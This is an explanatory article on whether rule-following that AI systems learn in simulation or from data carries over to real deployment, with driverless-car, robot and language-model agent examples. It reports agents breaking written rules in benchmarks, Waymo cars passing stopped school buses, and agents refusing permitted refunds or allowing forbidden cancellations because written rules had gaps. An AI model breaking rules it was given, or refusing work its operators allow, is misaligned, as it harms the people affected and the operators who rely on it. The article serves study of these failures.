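# Whether rule-following learned in simulation or from data carries over to real-world deployment

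## What a learned rule is and what it means for it to transfer

Driverless cars, robots and software agents learn much of their behaviour in simulators or from recorded data, then work in conditions that differ from both. Their performance often drops as a result, and engineers call this drop the sim-to-real gap. Most research on it concerns skill, such as whether a robot that walks in a simulator can also walk on gravel. Rule-following is a separate question, because a system that kept a rule throughout training may still break it on the street or in a company's database.

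Suppose a driverless car approaches a school bus that has stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped while the bus shows these signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a notice from the NTSB, the American accident investigator. This is a *rule*, meaning a requirement on behaviour that holds whether or not breaking it would help the task, so the car must wait even if its passenger will miss a train. The car's *policy* is the learned mapping from what it observes (camera images, radar returns, its own speed) to what it does (steer, brake, accelerate).

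Each approach to a stopped school bus is one *encounter* with the rule, and the *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by the number of encounters. Dividing by miles instead can make violations look rare. In October 2025 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, said Waymo's driverless fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Suppose a fleet of that size met 500 stopped school buses in a week and illegally passed ten. Its violation rate would be two per cent, but it would have committed only one violation per 200,000 miles. The rate per mile would also fall to zero in the school holidays without any change in the policy.

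A learned rule is a pattern in how a policy behaves, not a line of code. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, and "the car has learned to stop for school buses" summarises what the car does across many encounters. The same stops could come from a policy that responds to flashing red lights, to large yellow vehicles or to the braking of the car in front. Programmers can add a *runtime check*, explicit code that blocks or replaces a learned action while the system runs, for instance by holding the brakes for as long as a detector registers an extended stop arm. The violation rate then reflects both the policy and the check, so comparing it with the rate from a simulation that ran without the check would be misleading.

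### Where the obedience comes from

One way to train a policy to follow rules is with rewards and penalties in a simulator. A program scores each step the policy takes (positive for progress along the route, negative for passing the bus), and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that raise the total over many simulated drives. Developers can also track violations separately from the reward, giving each one a *cost* and training the policy to earn the highest reward it can while keeping the total cost within a *budget*.

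*Imitation learning* trains a policy on recorded behaviour, usually human. The algorithm compares the policy's output at each recorded moment with what the driver did, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Nobody has to state the rule, but the recordings don't mark violations as wrong, and human drivers commit many. At one stopped bus in Austin, the NTSB counted five passenger vehicles that drove past, in addition to a driverless one.

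*Language-model agents* are language models that act through tools such as browsers, databases and command lines. Developers usually teach them rules by training the model on text that states the rules and on sample exchanges that follow them, which makes compliant outputs more probable. Human or automatic graders may then score new outputs, and further training favours those with high scores. The agent also receives rules in its instructions during use. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents in office software, includes rules such as asking the user before deleting a customer record.

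How much a test of these policies reveals depends on whether the policy's actions affect what happens next. In an *open-loop test*, engineers play a recording to the car's software and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. If the policy would have crept forward where the human driver stayed stopped, the next frame still shows the view from the stopped car. In a *closed-loop test*, the car's movement changes what it observes next, so small errors can build up and carry the car into situations that no recording contains. These situations are one form of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

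### Defining the gap

Researchers describe the loop of observing and acting as a Markov decision process. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, give it five elements. The states are all the situations that can occur: where the car, the bus and the children are, how fast each moves, whether the stop arm is out. The actions are everything the car can do. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and the word "Markov" signals that nothing earlier matters. A reward attaches a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. Reward-based learning seeks the policy π with the highest expected discounted total:

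J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps ahead counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of its full value, so a smaller gain that comes sooner can outweigh it. The rule itself is not one of the five elements, so it has to enter through the reward or a separate cost. Cars also rarely observe the full state; a lorry may hide the bus, for example. The version of the process that allows for this is called partially observable.

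The scheme describes the situation in which a policy acts, however the policy came about, which makes it usable for language-model agents too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, make that extension and take over a definition from Da and colleagues:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, ψₛ is its value in simulation and ψᵣ is its value in reality. Both values are for the same policy and must be measured in the same way. If a car completes 95 per cent of its trips in simulation and 88 per cent on the road, the gap is 7 percentage points. A positive gap means the policy performs worse in reality than in simulation.

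For violation rates a higher number is worse, and the same subtraction would turn a deterioration into a negative gap. The *transfer gap* of a rule therefore reverses the order:

transfer gap = violation rate in the field − violation rate in simulation

A car that illegally passes 1 per cent of stopped buses in simulation and 4 per cent on the road has a transfer gap of plus 3 percentage points. The gap is v(field) − v(sim), where v is the violation rate. Liu and colleagues subtract the field value from the simulation value, but their definition gives the same gap if the measure ψ is the compliance rate, 1 − v, because (1 − v(sim)) − (1 − v(field)) = v(field) − v(sim). For systems trained on recordings or written examples, held-out data, meaning examples the developers kept back from training, replace the simulator.

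Some definitions of the transfer gap ignore its direction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines its performance gap as an absolute difference, which gives the same value to a car that breaks the rule more often on the road and to one that breaks it less often. That makes it a poor measure for judging safety. However, the paper usefully distinguishes the difference between two environments from the difference in how a given policy performs in them, and it holds that an exact copy of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary. A simulator with crude cardboard trees may cause no transfer gap for the school-bus rule, while a photorealistic one without stop arms very likely would. A car whose behaviour transfers perfectly, with a gap of zero, can still break the rule, for example by passing one stopped bus in ten both in simulation and on the road.

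### Four places where simulation and reality part

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to differences in observation, action, transition and reward.

Observations can differ between the simulator and the road even when the street is the same. In the simulator, the policy may receive a clean signal that a school bus's stop arm is out. On the road, low sun can wash out the red lights, so the car drives past a bus it would have stopped for in training. Software agents mostly observe text, and Liu and colleagues take their main example from work on requests in several languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 made errors on 13.5 per cent of English requests and 28.5 per cent of Chinese ones, while the rates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B were 5.5 and 46.5 per cent. The agents often chose the right tool but copied Chinese words into fields where the software expected English. A rule against writing to customers on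 a do-not-contact list could fail the same way if the agent looks up a name in the wrong script and finds nothing.

An action gap is a difference between the action the policy requests and the one that takes place. Many simulators apply the brakes at once, but real brakes respond with a delay. At 35 miles an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds carries the car nearly five metres further, perhaps past the point where it had to stop. A software agent acts through tools. Suppose an agent trained with a tool named "archive" that hides a record, and a company's system contains a second tool of the same name that erases it. The agent can make the same choice it made in training and break a rule against deletion. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault report in which two servers did register tools under the same name, and the software running the agent froze.

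The transition gap concerns what happens next. In a simulator where every school bus retracts its stop arm after twenty seconds, a policy that drives on after twenty seconds, whatever the arm does, would never break the rule. It would break the rule at the first real bus that waits longer for a late child. Software agents can face the same gap when a tool call fails or stalls. An agent that orders a refund, then orders it again because the connection timed out, breaks the rule of one refund per purchase if the payment system had already processed the first order. This error cannot occur in a test environment where every call succeeds immediately.

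A reward gap arises when the training reward leaves out part of what matters in deployment. A simulator might penalize the car for collisions and lost time but not for passing a stopped bus when no child is near, which is still illegal. An agent with a spending limit might train on a score that counts only correct answers, and then choose a service with a hidden usage fee. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic lights, treats this gap separately because it changes the measure of success. Scores from simulation and deployment then can't simply be subtracted, as they can when only observations, actions or transitions differ. *Sim2Signal* instead uses regret, the shortfall against a policy trained directly on the real objective. For rules, one can avoid the problem by counting violations by the law's definition in both simulation and deployment, whatever the simulator rewarded. The car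 trained without a penalty for passing buses would then already show a high violation rate in simulation, and its transfer gap could be close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the four parts separately. They disturbed 199 single-step tasks in 22 ways and tested 21 models on the disturbed versions, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Disturbing observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, disturbing actions mostly by 10 to 20, disturbing transitions by about 30 and disturbing rewards by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy.

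The ranking of which part of the loop is weakest may not hold generally. The observation disturbances were typing errors and rewordings, but the switch from English to Chinese that Liu and colleagues describe, also a change to observations, lowered one model's score by 41 points. The reward disturbances were misleading tool names and descriptions, which strictly speaking reach the agent as observations. Every transition test included a failure by design, so the figures measure the damage when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur in use. The tests scored task accuracy, so none of the 22 disturbances yields a violation rate, although the four-part scheme would work equally well for measuring one. The usual countermeasure, *domain randomisation* (training across many simulators with randomly varied settings), also has to be tested separately for skill and for rule-following.

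### Losing skill and breaking the rule

Skill can transfer to the road when compliance with a rule does not, and compliance can transfer when skill does not. Suppose that two cars each complete 95 per cent of their trips on time in simulation and illegally pass 1 per cent of stopped school buses. On the road, the first car brakes for shadows and plastic bags and completes only 70 per cent of its trips on time, but it still illegally passes 1 per cent of stopped buses. Its gap in task success is 25 points and its transfer gap is zero. The second car still completes 95 per cent of its trips on time but illegally passes 12 per cent of stopped buses, so it has no gap in task success and a transfer gap of 11 points. A company that looked only at on-time trips would hold back the first car and release the second.

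The mistake would be slow to show up in trip statistics. If a car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 500 and breaks the rule 12 per cent of the time, only about one trip in 4,200 includes a violation, and the car still arrives on time because passing the bus saves half a minute. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a real case of cars driving skilfully while breaking the rule, in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on, without any collision, to avoid holding up the bus.

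Low skill can make an agent look more compliant than it is, because an agent that completes no tasks may also break no rules. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, therefore reports the share of tasks completed, the share that comply with the written security policy and the share that do both. The combined figure is a sensible standard for deciding whether to release an agent, but it does not show why performance fell, because a drop from 60 to 40 per cent could come from lost skill, more rule-breaking or both.

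Levy and colleagues tested three agents, which on average completed 24.3 per cent of tasks but only 15.0 per cent without a violation, so the agents broke at least one rule in about 38 per cent of the tasks they completed. Both figures come from the same test environment, so the difference between them does not measure transfer. The rate of completion without a violation also fell from 18.2 per cent on tasks with one rule in force to 7.1 per cent on tasks with five or more. Part of such a fall is expected even if agents follow each rule as reliably as before, because an agent that keeps each of five rules 95 per cent of the time, independently, keeps all five only 77 per cent of the time. A violation rate per encounter, calculated separately for each rule, does not rise just because a task has more rules.

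## Stating the rule and deciding what to leave to learning

Calculating a violation rate requires a definition of a violation that a program can apply to every encounter. Statutes and company handbooks rarely contain such a definition, so engineers have to write it themselves. Their choices affect both how many violations are counted and what behaviour training produces.

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop for a school bus. They may go on once the bus starts moving again, the bus driver waves them through or the signal is switched off.

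A program needs measurable quantities in place of the statute's words. The statute requires a stop "before reaching the school bus" but doesn't specify a line or distance, so the engineer has to draw a line across the lane, perhaps level with the nearer bumper or three metres before it. If the line is three metres before the bumper and a car stops 1.5 metres past the line, the program will record a violation even though the car stopped before reaching the bus, as the statute requires.

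To apply the exceptions, the car also needs a map or a camera that can tell a raised median from a painted lane. Drivers need not stop for a school bus if a physical barrier or an intervening space separates their roadway from the bus's, but a left-turn lane does not count as separation, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's notice *DPS Reminds Drivers to Obey Traffic Laws, Watch For Children* (2016).

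### Temporal logic and robustness

Engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how conditions change over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary conditions such as "the signal is on". The core of the school-bus rule becomes:

always (duty → d > 0)

The variable d is the distance in metres from the car's front bumper to the line, and d is negative once the bumper has crossed it. "Duty" is true while the bus stands on the same roadway with its signal on and its driver has not waved the car through. The arrow means "if … then", so the formula requires nothing while duty is false.

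Checking this formula returns only true or false. A *robustness value* also measures how far the behaviour is from a violation, or how far into one. The condition d > 0 has the value d. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period and "eventually" takes the largest. A condition that is only true or false, such as duty, counts as plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false.

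"If duty, then d > 0" means the same as "not duty, or d > 0", so its value is the larger of minus duty and d. That equals d while the duty holds and plus infinity when it does not. The value of the whole formula is therefore the smallest distance to the line while the duty held. A car whose distances, second by second, are 30, 18, 9, 4 and 4 metres scores +4. Another car that stops at the same place and then creeps forward, giving 30, 18, 9, 4, 1 and −1.5 metres, scores −1.5. Twenty seconds of correct waiting would not raise that score, because "always" takes the lowest value over time.

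The statute requires a car to stop, but the formula gives a score above zero to a car that rolls slowly towards the bus and doesn't reach the line before the signal goes off. An engineer can add a condition on speed, but calculating the robustness value then means comparing metres with metres per second, and the result depends on how the engineer scales them. The formula also penalizes a car when the signal comes on too late for it to stop. At 35 miles an hour, a car needs about 25 metres to stop under firm braking, so if the lights start flashing when it is ten metres from the line, it will get a negative score whatever it does.

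*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* describes keeping a digital rule true to the intent of the original as an unresolved problem. It proposes combining equivalence verification, which tests whether two versions of a rule permit the same behaviour, with model checking, which exhaustively searches the possible runs of a model. These methods can expose a badly written formula before anyone uses it, but they can't ensure that the formula receives correct inputs on the road.

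### A correct formula with wrong inputs

A simulator stores the true state of the bus's lights, so a checker inside it can evaluate the rule exactly. On the road, the car gets d and duty from its cameras, radar and map. If the camera misses the flashing lights, duty is false and the formula returns plus infinity, which counts as perfect compliance, even as the car illegally passes the bus. A person can also supply a wrong input, as a remote-assistance worker did for a driverless car in January 2026.

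Such errors also distort the violation rate. Suppose the fleet in the earlier example, which illegally passed ten of 500 stopped school buses, had failed to detect the lights on those ten. Its own log would omit them and show 490 encounters with no violations. If the same policy also had no violations in simulation, the company would calculate a transfer gap of zero instead of 2 percentage points. To find the missing ten, it would need an outside record, such as video from cameras on the buses.

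### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule at once. Suppose a car must pass pedestrians at a distance of at least 1.5 metres and must not cross a solid line, and a pedestrian steps into the road too close for it to stop. Path A stays half a metre inside the line but passes the pedestrian at 0.9 metres, so its robustness values are −0.6 for the pedestrian rule and +0.5 for the line rule. Path B crosses the line by 0.4 metres but passes the pedestrian at 1.6 metres, so its values are +0.1 and −0.4. If the program adds the values, it chooses A, which totals −0.1 against −0.3 for B.

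A *rulebook* avoids this result by ranking the rules. The program compares the paths on the highest-ranking rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If the pedestrian rule ranks highest, the program chooses B. But it should treat all values above zero as equal. Otherwise, it would cross the line by a metre to pass the pedestrian at 1.65 metres instead of 1.6.

Traffic law does not always settle which rule takes priority when two conflict, so somebody has to decide the ranking. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of traffic-rule questions for AI models, puts pedestrian safety first, followed by giving way to emergency vehicles, the commands of officers at the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings. The Texas school-bus statute avoids one possible conflict by ending the duty to wait when the bus driver waves traffic on.

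Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) applied formulas and a rule order to German interstates in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*. Their motion planner, a program that compares possible paths for the car, looks two seconds ahead, and they wanted to catch violations that happen later than that. Suppose a car at 130 kilometres an hour is 100 metres behind a lorry doing 80, and must keep a gap of 65 metres. After two seconds the gap is still 72 metres, so the planner finds no violation if the car holds its speed, but the car breaks the rule about half a second later.

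Their remedy uses a *critic*, a network that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. Usually a second network, the actor, chooses the actions, but Huang and colleagues replaced it with the motion planner. They trained the critic with robustness as the reward and used its estimates to rank the planner's paths. A path can then score poorly even if the violation it leads to comes after the two seconds. They demonstrated this with heat maps and training curves from 100 recorded scenes. They did not measure violation rates or test the method on a road, so how many violations it prevents is unknown.

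### Gaps in the written rule

A system can also follow a rule exactly and still do the wrong thing, because the rule as written differs from what its owner needs. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, studied this problem in language-model agents. They treat a set of rules as a function that permits or denies each action a in each situation σ, and define the gap as the cases on which the written and the required rules disagree:

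gap = {(σ, a) : written(σ, a) ≠ required(σ, a)}

An execution failure occurs when an agent breaks the written rules, and an alignment failure occurs when it follows the written rules but breaks the required ones. A driverless car stopped for a school bus could have an alignment failure. If its runtime check holds the brakes only while the bus's stop arm is out, it will release them when the arm folds in, even if the lights are still flashing and the law still requires the car to wait.

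Choi and colleagues built their test from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Audits had found tasks where the answer key contradicted the written rules. Choi and colleagues kept these contradictions and treated the answer key as what the company really wanted. For example, one airline rule grants a refund to insured passengers who cancel "given health or weather reasons", but the answer key also accepts other unforeseen circumstances. A shop rule allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, so a customer with a broken chair cannot get an identical one. Another airline rule grants compensation for a delay only if the passenger asks to change or cancel the flight, although the company owes it either way.

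For each task with a gap, they wrote three more: a simpler version, one with a different customer and one with added distractions. This gave 21 new airline tasks and 9 new shop tasks. Agents handled the tasks in sequence, and after each one a developer explained what the agent should have done.

The proposed method, PolicyBank, gives the agent a memory with an entry for each tool action, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists when it applies, what the agent must verify and which customers qualify. After each task, a separate language model reads the transcript and the feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed correctly on a single attempt.

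| Agent and setting | Original tasks, written rules only | Gap tasks, written rules only | Gap tasks with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66 | 1 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62 | 30 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shop | 82 | 31 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 87 | 47 | 78 |

The scores with written rules alone are low partly because Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in the rules among tasks that four leading models had consistently failed. The improvement depended on detailed feedback. Gemini scored 31 per cent on the airline tasks when the feedback was only pass or fail, 74 per cent when it included an explanation, and 90 per cent when a person corrected the rule. With the 74 per cent score, PolicyBank closed 82 per cent of the difference between having no memory and having the human correction. On the stricter measure of succeeding four times out of four, PolicyBank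 scored 48 per cent and the human correction 87 per cent, so PolicyBank closed only about 55 per cent of the difference.

Correcting one gap in a rule can create another. After the agent learned that the insurance covered more than illness and weather, it let a passenger cancel voluntarily, which the company did not permit. It needed a later correction to separate the two cases. In Choi and colleagues' examples, the written rule led the agent to refuse something the company would have allowed. A rule that permits something the company wants to forbid may be harder to discover, because the customer has no reason to complain.

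### How a runtime check replaces an action

A violation caused by a gap in the written rule will also get past a runtime check, because the check enforces the same flawed rule. If the rule is right, a check can still prevent violations that a policy would otherwise commit. Engineers often call a check that replaces forbidden actions a *shield*. A shield for the school-bus rule might work like this:

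1. The policy proposes an action, such as holding the current speed for the next half-second.
2. The shield takes the latest estimates of speed and distance and predicts where the action would leave the car.
3. It calculates whether the car could still stop before the line from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the shield substitutes a permitted one, such as firm braking.
5. The sensors take new readings and the cycle starts again.

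The third step is the most important. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and is 20 metres from the line. If it held that speed for half a second, it would still be 14 metres from the line and would not have broken the rule. But stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, which is 14.4 metres if the brakes provide 5 metres per second squared, so the car could no longer stop in time. The shield therefore has to reject that action and brake now, which stops the car 5.6 metres before the line.

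This result depends on how accurate the shield's model of the car is. A brake delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3.6 metres to the stopping distance and leaves a margin of 2 metres. If the road is also wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 24 metres to stop and ends up 4 metres past the line, even though the shield worked as programmed. A shield that assumed wet roads and slow brakes would have acted earlier, but it would also brake needlessly on most dry days.

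A shield also makes it harder to measure whether the policy itself learned the rule. A car might commit no violations in simulation or on the road, while the shield overrides its policy at 1 per cent of stopped buses in simulation and 15 per cent on the road. The car as a whole has no transfer gap, but its policy relies on the shield much more on the road. Developers should therefore count interventions per encounter as well as violations.

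Software agents can have shields too. For example, a program can block a request to delete a customer record unless the user has confirmed it. Choi and colleagues mention shields that use another language model to review each action, and others that turn the written rules into executable code. The result of an action is often easier to predict for a software agent than for a car, because the request names the record and the operation. But the shield still has to determine correctly whether the user confirmed.

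### Enforcing a rule or learning it

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcement with learning on the same driving systems. It programmed the rules of 34 Russian traffic signs into a simulator, each with an automatic checker, and placed the signs on sections of the real Moscow street map. In many of the resulting scenes, the car would gain by breaking a rule. In those that test routing, for example, the shortest route to the destination is prohibited, but a longer legal one is available.

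They first tested eight planners that had no explicit access to the rules. Averaged across 29 types of scene, these planners reached the destination without violating the tested sign in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of scenes. CaRL, which was trained with rewards for completing its route, reached the destination most often, in 73.7 per cent of scenes, but least often did so without violating the sign. None of the planners had been trained on the tested rules, so their low scores do not show that rules are hard to learn.

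The researchers then added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to each planner without changing its network. CaRL's combined score rose from 2.9 to 80.0 per cent. They also ran all eight constrained planners on the training scenes and retrained one planner, PlanT-2, on the 36,828 successful drives they collected. PlanT-2 had originally learned by imitation. The table compares its three versions. Every row except the last shows the percentage of scenes in which the car arrived without violating the tested sign.

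| | Original | With enforced rules | Retrained on compliant drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scene types | 5.9 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Giving way | 5.8 | 82.6 | 57.2 |
| Speed limits | 29.8 | 98.0 | 96.2 |
| Obstacles and closed lanes | 0.7 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| Choice of route | 1.1 | 38.8 | 58.4 |
| Scenes with a collision | 43.3 | 28.5 | 12.0 |

Enforcement did best at giving way, where much of the task is to brake at the right moment. Retraining did best where the car had to steer around something or find another route. This makes sense because a constraint can forbid a turn without helping the planner reach its destination another way. The retrained planner violated the tested sign in 3.4 per cent of its 5,800 scenes, but in about 19 per cent of those with crosswalks or roundabouts. It also still depended on explicit rules, which had produced the drives it learned from.

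These results support explicit enforcement, and so does easier maintenance. An engineer can read a formula, test it separately and change it on the day the law changes, whereas a learned rule requires new training and new tests. Formulas also carry over fairly well between countries. Smirnova and colleagues looked for equivalents of their 34 signs in six other countries and found them for between 84 per cent (France) and 100 per cent (Turkey).

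Supporters of learning reply that experts have to write and update every formula by hand, which becomes laborious when a rule depends on context. A filter that rejects a planner's paths also takes extra computation, and Smirnova and colleagues warn that it can fail in new ways under distribution shift. A policy that has learned the rule can take it into account from the start. It might begin slowing smoothly a hundred metres from a stopped school bus, whereas a filter would intervene only when the car had almost no room left to stop.

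Critics of enforcement rightly add that a check inherits errors of perception and prediction, but a learned policy depends on the same sensors. Smirnova and colleagues tested this by hiding the identity of the signs from the retrained planner, while leaving the plates in place as unknown objects. Compliance across 580 scenes fell from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent. Only at crosswalk signs did it stay at 100 per cent, which they attribute to the visible pedestrians and road markings. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 such scenes and compliance at crosswalks in the full test was about 81 per cent, but it suggests that a learned policy has the advantage of drawing on several cues where a simple check reads only one. Designers can make a check less fragile by giving it a separate sensor, or by having it treat every stopped school bus as active until the camera confirms that the lights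 are off, although the car would then sometimes stop unnecessarily.

None of these tests measures a transfer gap. The simulator supplied each sign's identity and meaning directly, so the planners never had to read a sign that was dirty or hidden behind a tree. Work on robots has gone further. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to reach a destination and a backup policy to avoid collisions, which took over when the first proposed an unsafe action. They tested the result on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces. They also calculated a lower limit on how safely the robot would perform in new surroundings, assuming these resemble a random sample of the surroundings used to calculate it. For a school-bus rule, such a limit would be weak evidence of safety with low sun on the warning lights if the sample contained only overcast mornings.

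## Training for compliance in a simulator

A policy trained with rewards will tend to break a rule if doing so earns more reward, so developers have to penalize violations during training. A simulator is a good place for this because the policy can pass thousands of stopped school buses without endangering a child.

### Setting a budget for violations

The simplest approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. If passing a stopped bus saves time worth 3 points, the car still gains by passing with a penalty of 2, while a penalty of 300 may teach it to avoid any road where it could meet a bus. The developer has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, and that penalty may stop working when the routes or the traffic change.

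A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the developer state a limit instead. It adds a cost c for each step, for example 1 when the car illegally passes a bus and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. The policy then has to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

J(π) is the expected discounted reward, and C(π) is the expected discounted cost. The developer can lower the cost budget without changing the reward function.

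Because C(π) discounts later violations, it can differ greatly from the violation rate. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 adds only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to C(π). A policy that illegally passed every bus it met at that step would stay within a limit of 0.01 with a violation rate of 100 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the same violation would add about 0.61. Developers can also limit the undiscounted total, as He, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* for a wheeled robot steering around obstacles.

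The budget also applies to an average over many drives. If nine drives each have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 20, the average is 2, which may be within the budget. For this reason, He and colleagues limited the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst drives. At a level of 0.9 it covers the worst tenth, so in this example it equals 20. When they compared training methods in simulation, the constrained method with the lowest average cost (1.17, against 1.52 for their own) had collisions in 4.0 per cent of trials, against 1.7 per cent for theirs.

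A total over the whole drive has a similar weakness, because many harmless moments can add up to as much as one dangerous one. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, met this problem when they trained a drone to fly between cylinders. One existing method limits the total cost of a flight. With a limit of 5, only 10.3 per cent of simulated flights reached their goal. With a limit of 40, 97.7 per cent did, but 92.8 per cent of flights entered an obstacle. Tan and colleagues instead used a smooth approximation of the highest cost at any step:

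(1/κ) · log(average of exp(κcₜ))

A larger κ brings the result closer to the maximum. If nine steps each have a cost of 0.1 and one has a cost of 1, the average is 0.19, but the formula with κ = 20 gives 0.88. The limit then applies mainly to the drone's closest approach to an obstacle, which is what the rule is meant to govern.

### How a solver raises the price

A common way to meet the budget is to give violations a price, λ, and to adjust it during training. The policy learns to maximise J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and after each round the solver updates the price:

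new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose the car that gains 3 points by passing a bus meets one bus per drive, with a budget of 0.01, a step size of 2 and no discount. If the policy passes 40 per cent of the buses, the penalty for passing rises by 2 × (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.78 per round. After four such rounds it is 3.12, more than the 3 points gained. Once the policy stops passing buses, the penalty falls by 0.02 per round until passing becomes slightly worthwhile again, so it hovers around 3 without anyone having to know that figure in advance.

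Tan and colleagues compared fixed prices with an adjusted one on 10,240 simulated flights in which an obstacle stood between start and goal.

| Price of a violation | Flights that reached the goal (%) | Flights that entered an obstacle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Fixed at 16 | 67.9 | 8.7 |
| Fixed at 32 | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Adjusted during training | 100.0 | 0.4 |

The adjusted penalty ended at 2.29, lower than any of the fixed ones. It had started at 8, so the policy may have learned to fly around obstacles while violations were heavily penalized and kept doing so as the penalty fell.

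Fixed penalties can still work if their shape suits the task. An earlier method with a differently shaped penalty reached every goal on the same flights and never entered an obstacle, although it flew less efficiently. The adjusted penalty had a clearer advantage when Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and moved them closer together. Its policy reached the goal on 99.0 per cent of flights, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier method. But neither method followed the rule reliably in the denser scenes. In the worst 5 per cent of flights, the drone went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle with the adjusted penalty and at least 38 centimetres with the earlier method.

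Some solvers, such as CRPO, don't use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO estimates the policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is above the limit, the update reduces cost. Otherwise, it increases reward.

A developer who wants no violations can set the budget to zero, but solvers often struggle with that. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a remote-controlled car with a zero budget did not produce a policy that met the limit. Developers therefore usually set a small positive budget, which permits occasional violations even if training succeeds completely.

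### Training across many simulators

The solver enforces the budget only in the simulator it trains on. Domain randomisation aims to make the result hold more widely by varying the simulator's settings, so that the policy can't rely on one exact value for ground friction or motor strength. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.5, body masses between 60 and 150 per cent of the normal value, and motor torque limits between 15 and 25 newton metres. They found that randomisation alone was not enough when they moved their simulated robots to new surroundings.

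One reason is that developers have to choose what to vary. Varying colours and lighting won't prepare a car for slow brakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, points out that even methods that automatically widen the range of variation adapt only the settings someone selected.

When randomisation is combined with a budget, the solver normally meets the budget only on average over the simulators, so the policy can exceed it in some of them. Suppose that a policy has a cost of 4 in nine simulators and 13 in a tenth, where the road is icy. Its average cost is 4.9, within a budget of 5, but if the real road resembles the tenth simulator, the real cost will be about 13.

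A policy can also exceed the budget in reality after meeting it in every simulator. As and colleagues prove this with a small example. A machine chooses once between actions A and B, then stays in one of two states forever. Each step in the first state has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the second, both are zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total cost of entering the first state is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

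In the simulators, action A leads to the first state with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50. If the budget is 4.95, A just meets it, since 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, and the solver chooses A because it earns more. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher, so A comes to 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 and exceeds the budget, while B would have met it. Training on more such simulators wouldn't help, because they all underestimate these probabilities.

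In a simulated test by As and colleagues, widening the range of settings did not solve the problem either. They trained a race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car exceeded its budget in the test simulator every time.

A stricter alternative is to meet the budget in the worst simulator instead of the average one. This protects against the icy road, but the computation is harder, partly because the simulator that is worst for cost may not be worst for reward. This approach also gives no protection if reality lies outside the set of simulators, unless the developer adds a margin for that.

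### A bound on the real cost

How large the margin has to be depends on how much the simulators differ from reality. As and colleagues derive an upper limit:

C(real) ≤ C(sim) + γL/(1 − γ) × D

C(sim) is the average cost over the simulators. D is the average mismatch between the next state a simulator predicts and the real next state, over the situations the policy visits in simulation. If a simulator always puts the car at 10.00 metres and the real car always ends up at 10.05, the mismatch is 0.05. When outcomes are random, the mismatch is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones.

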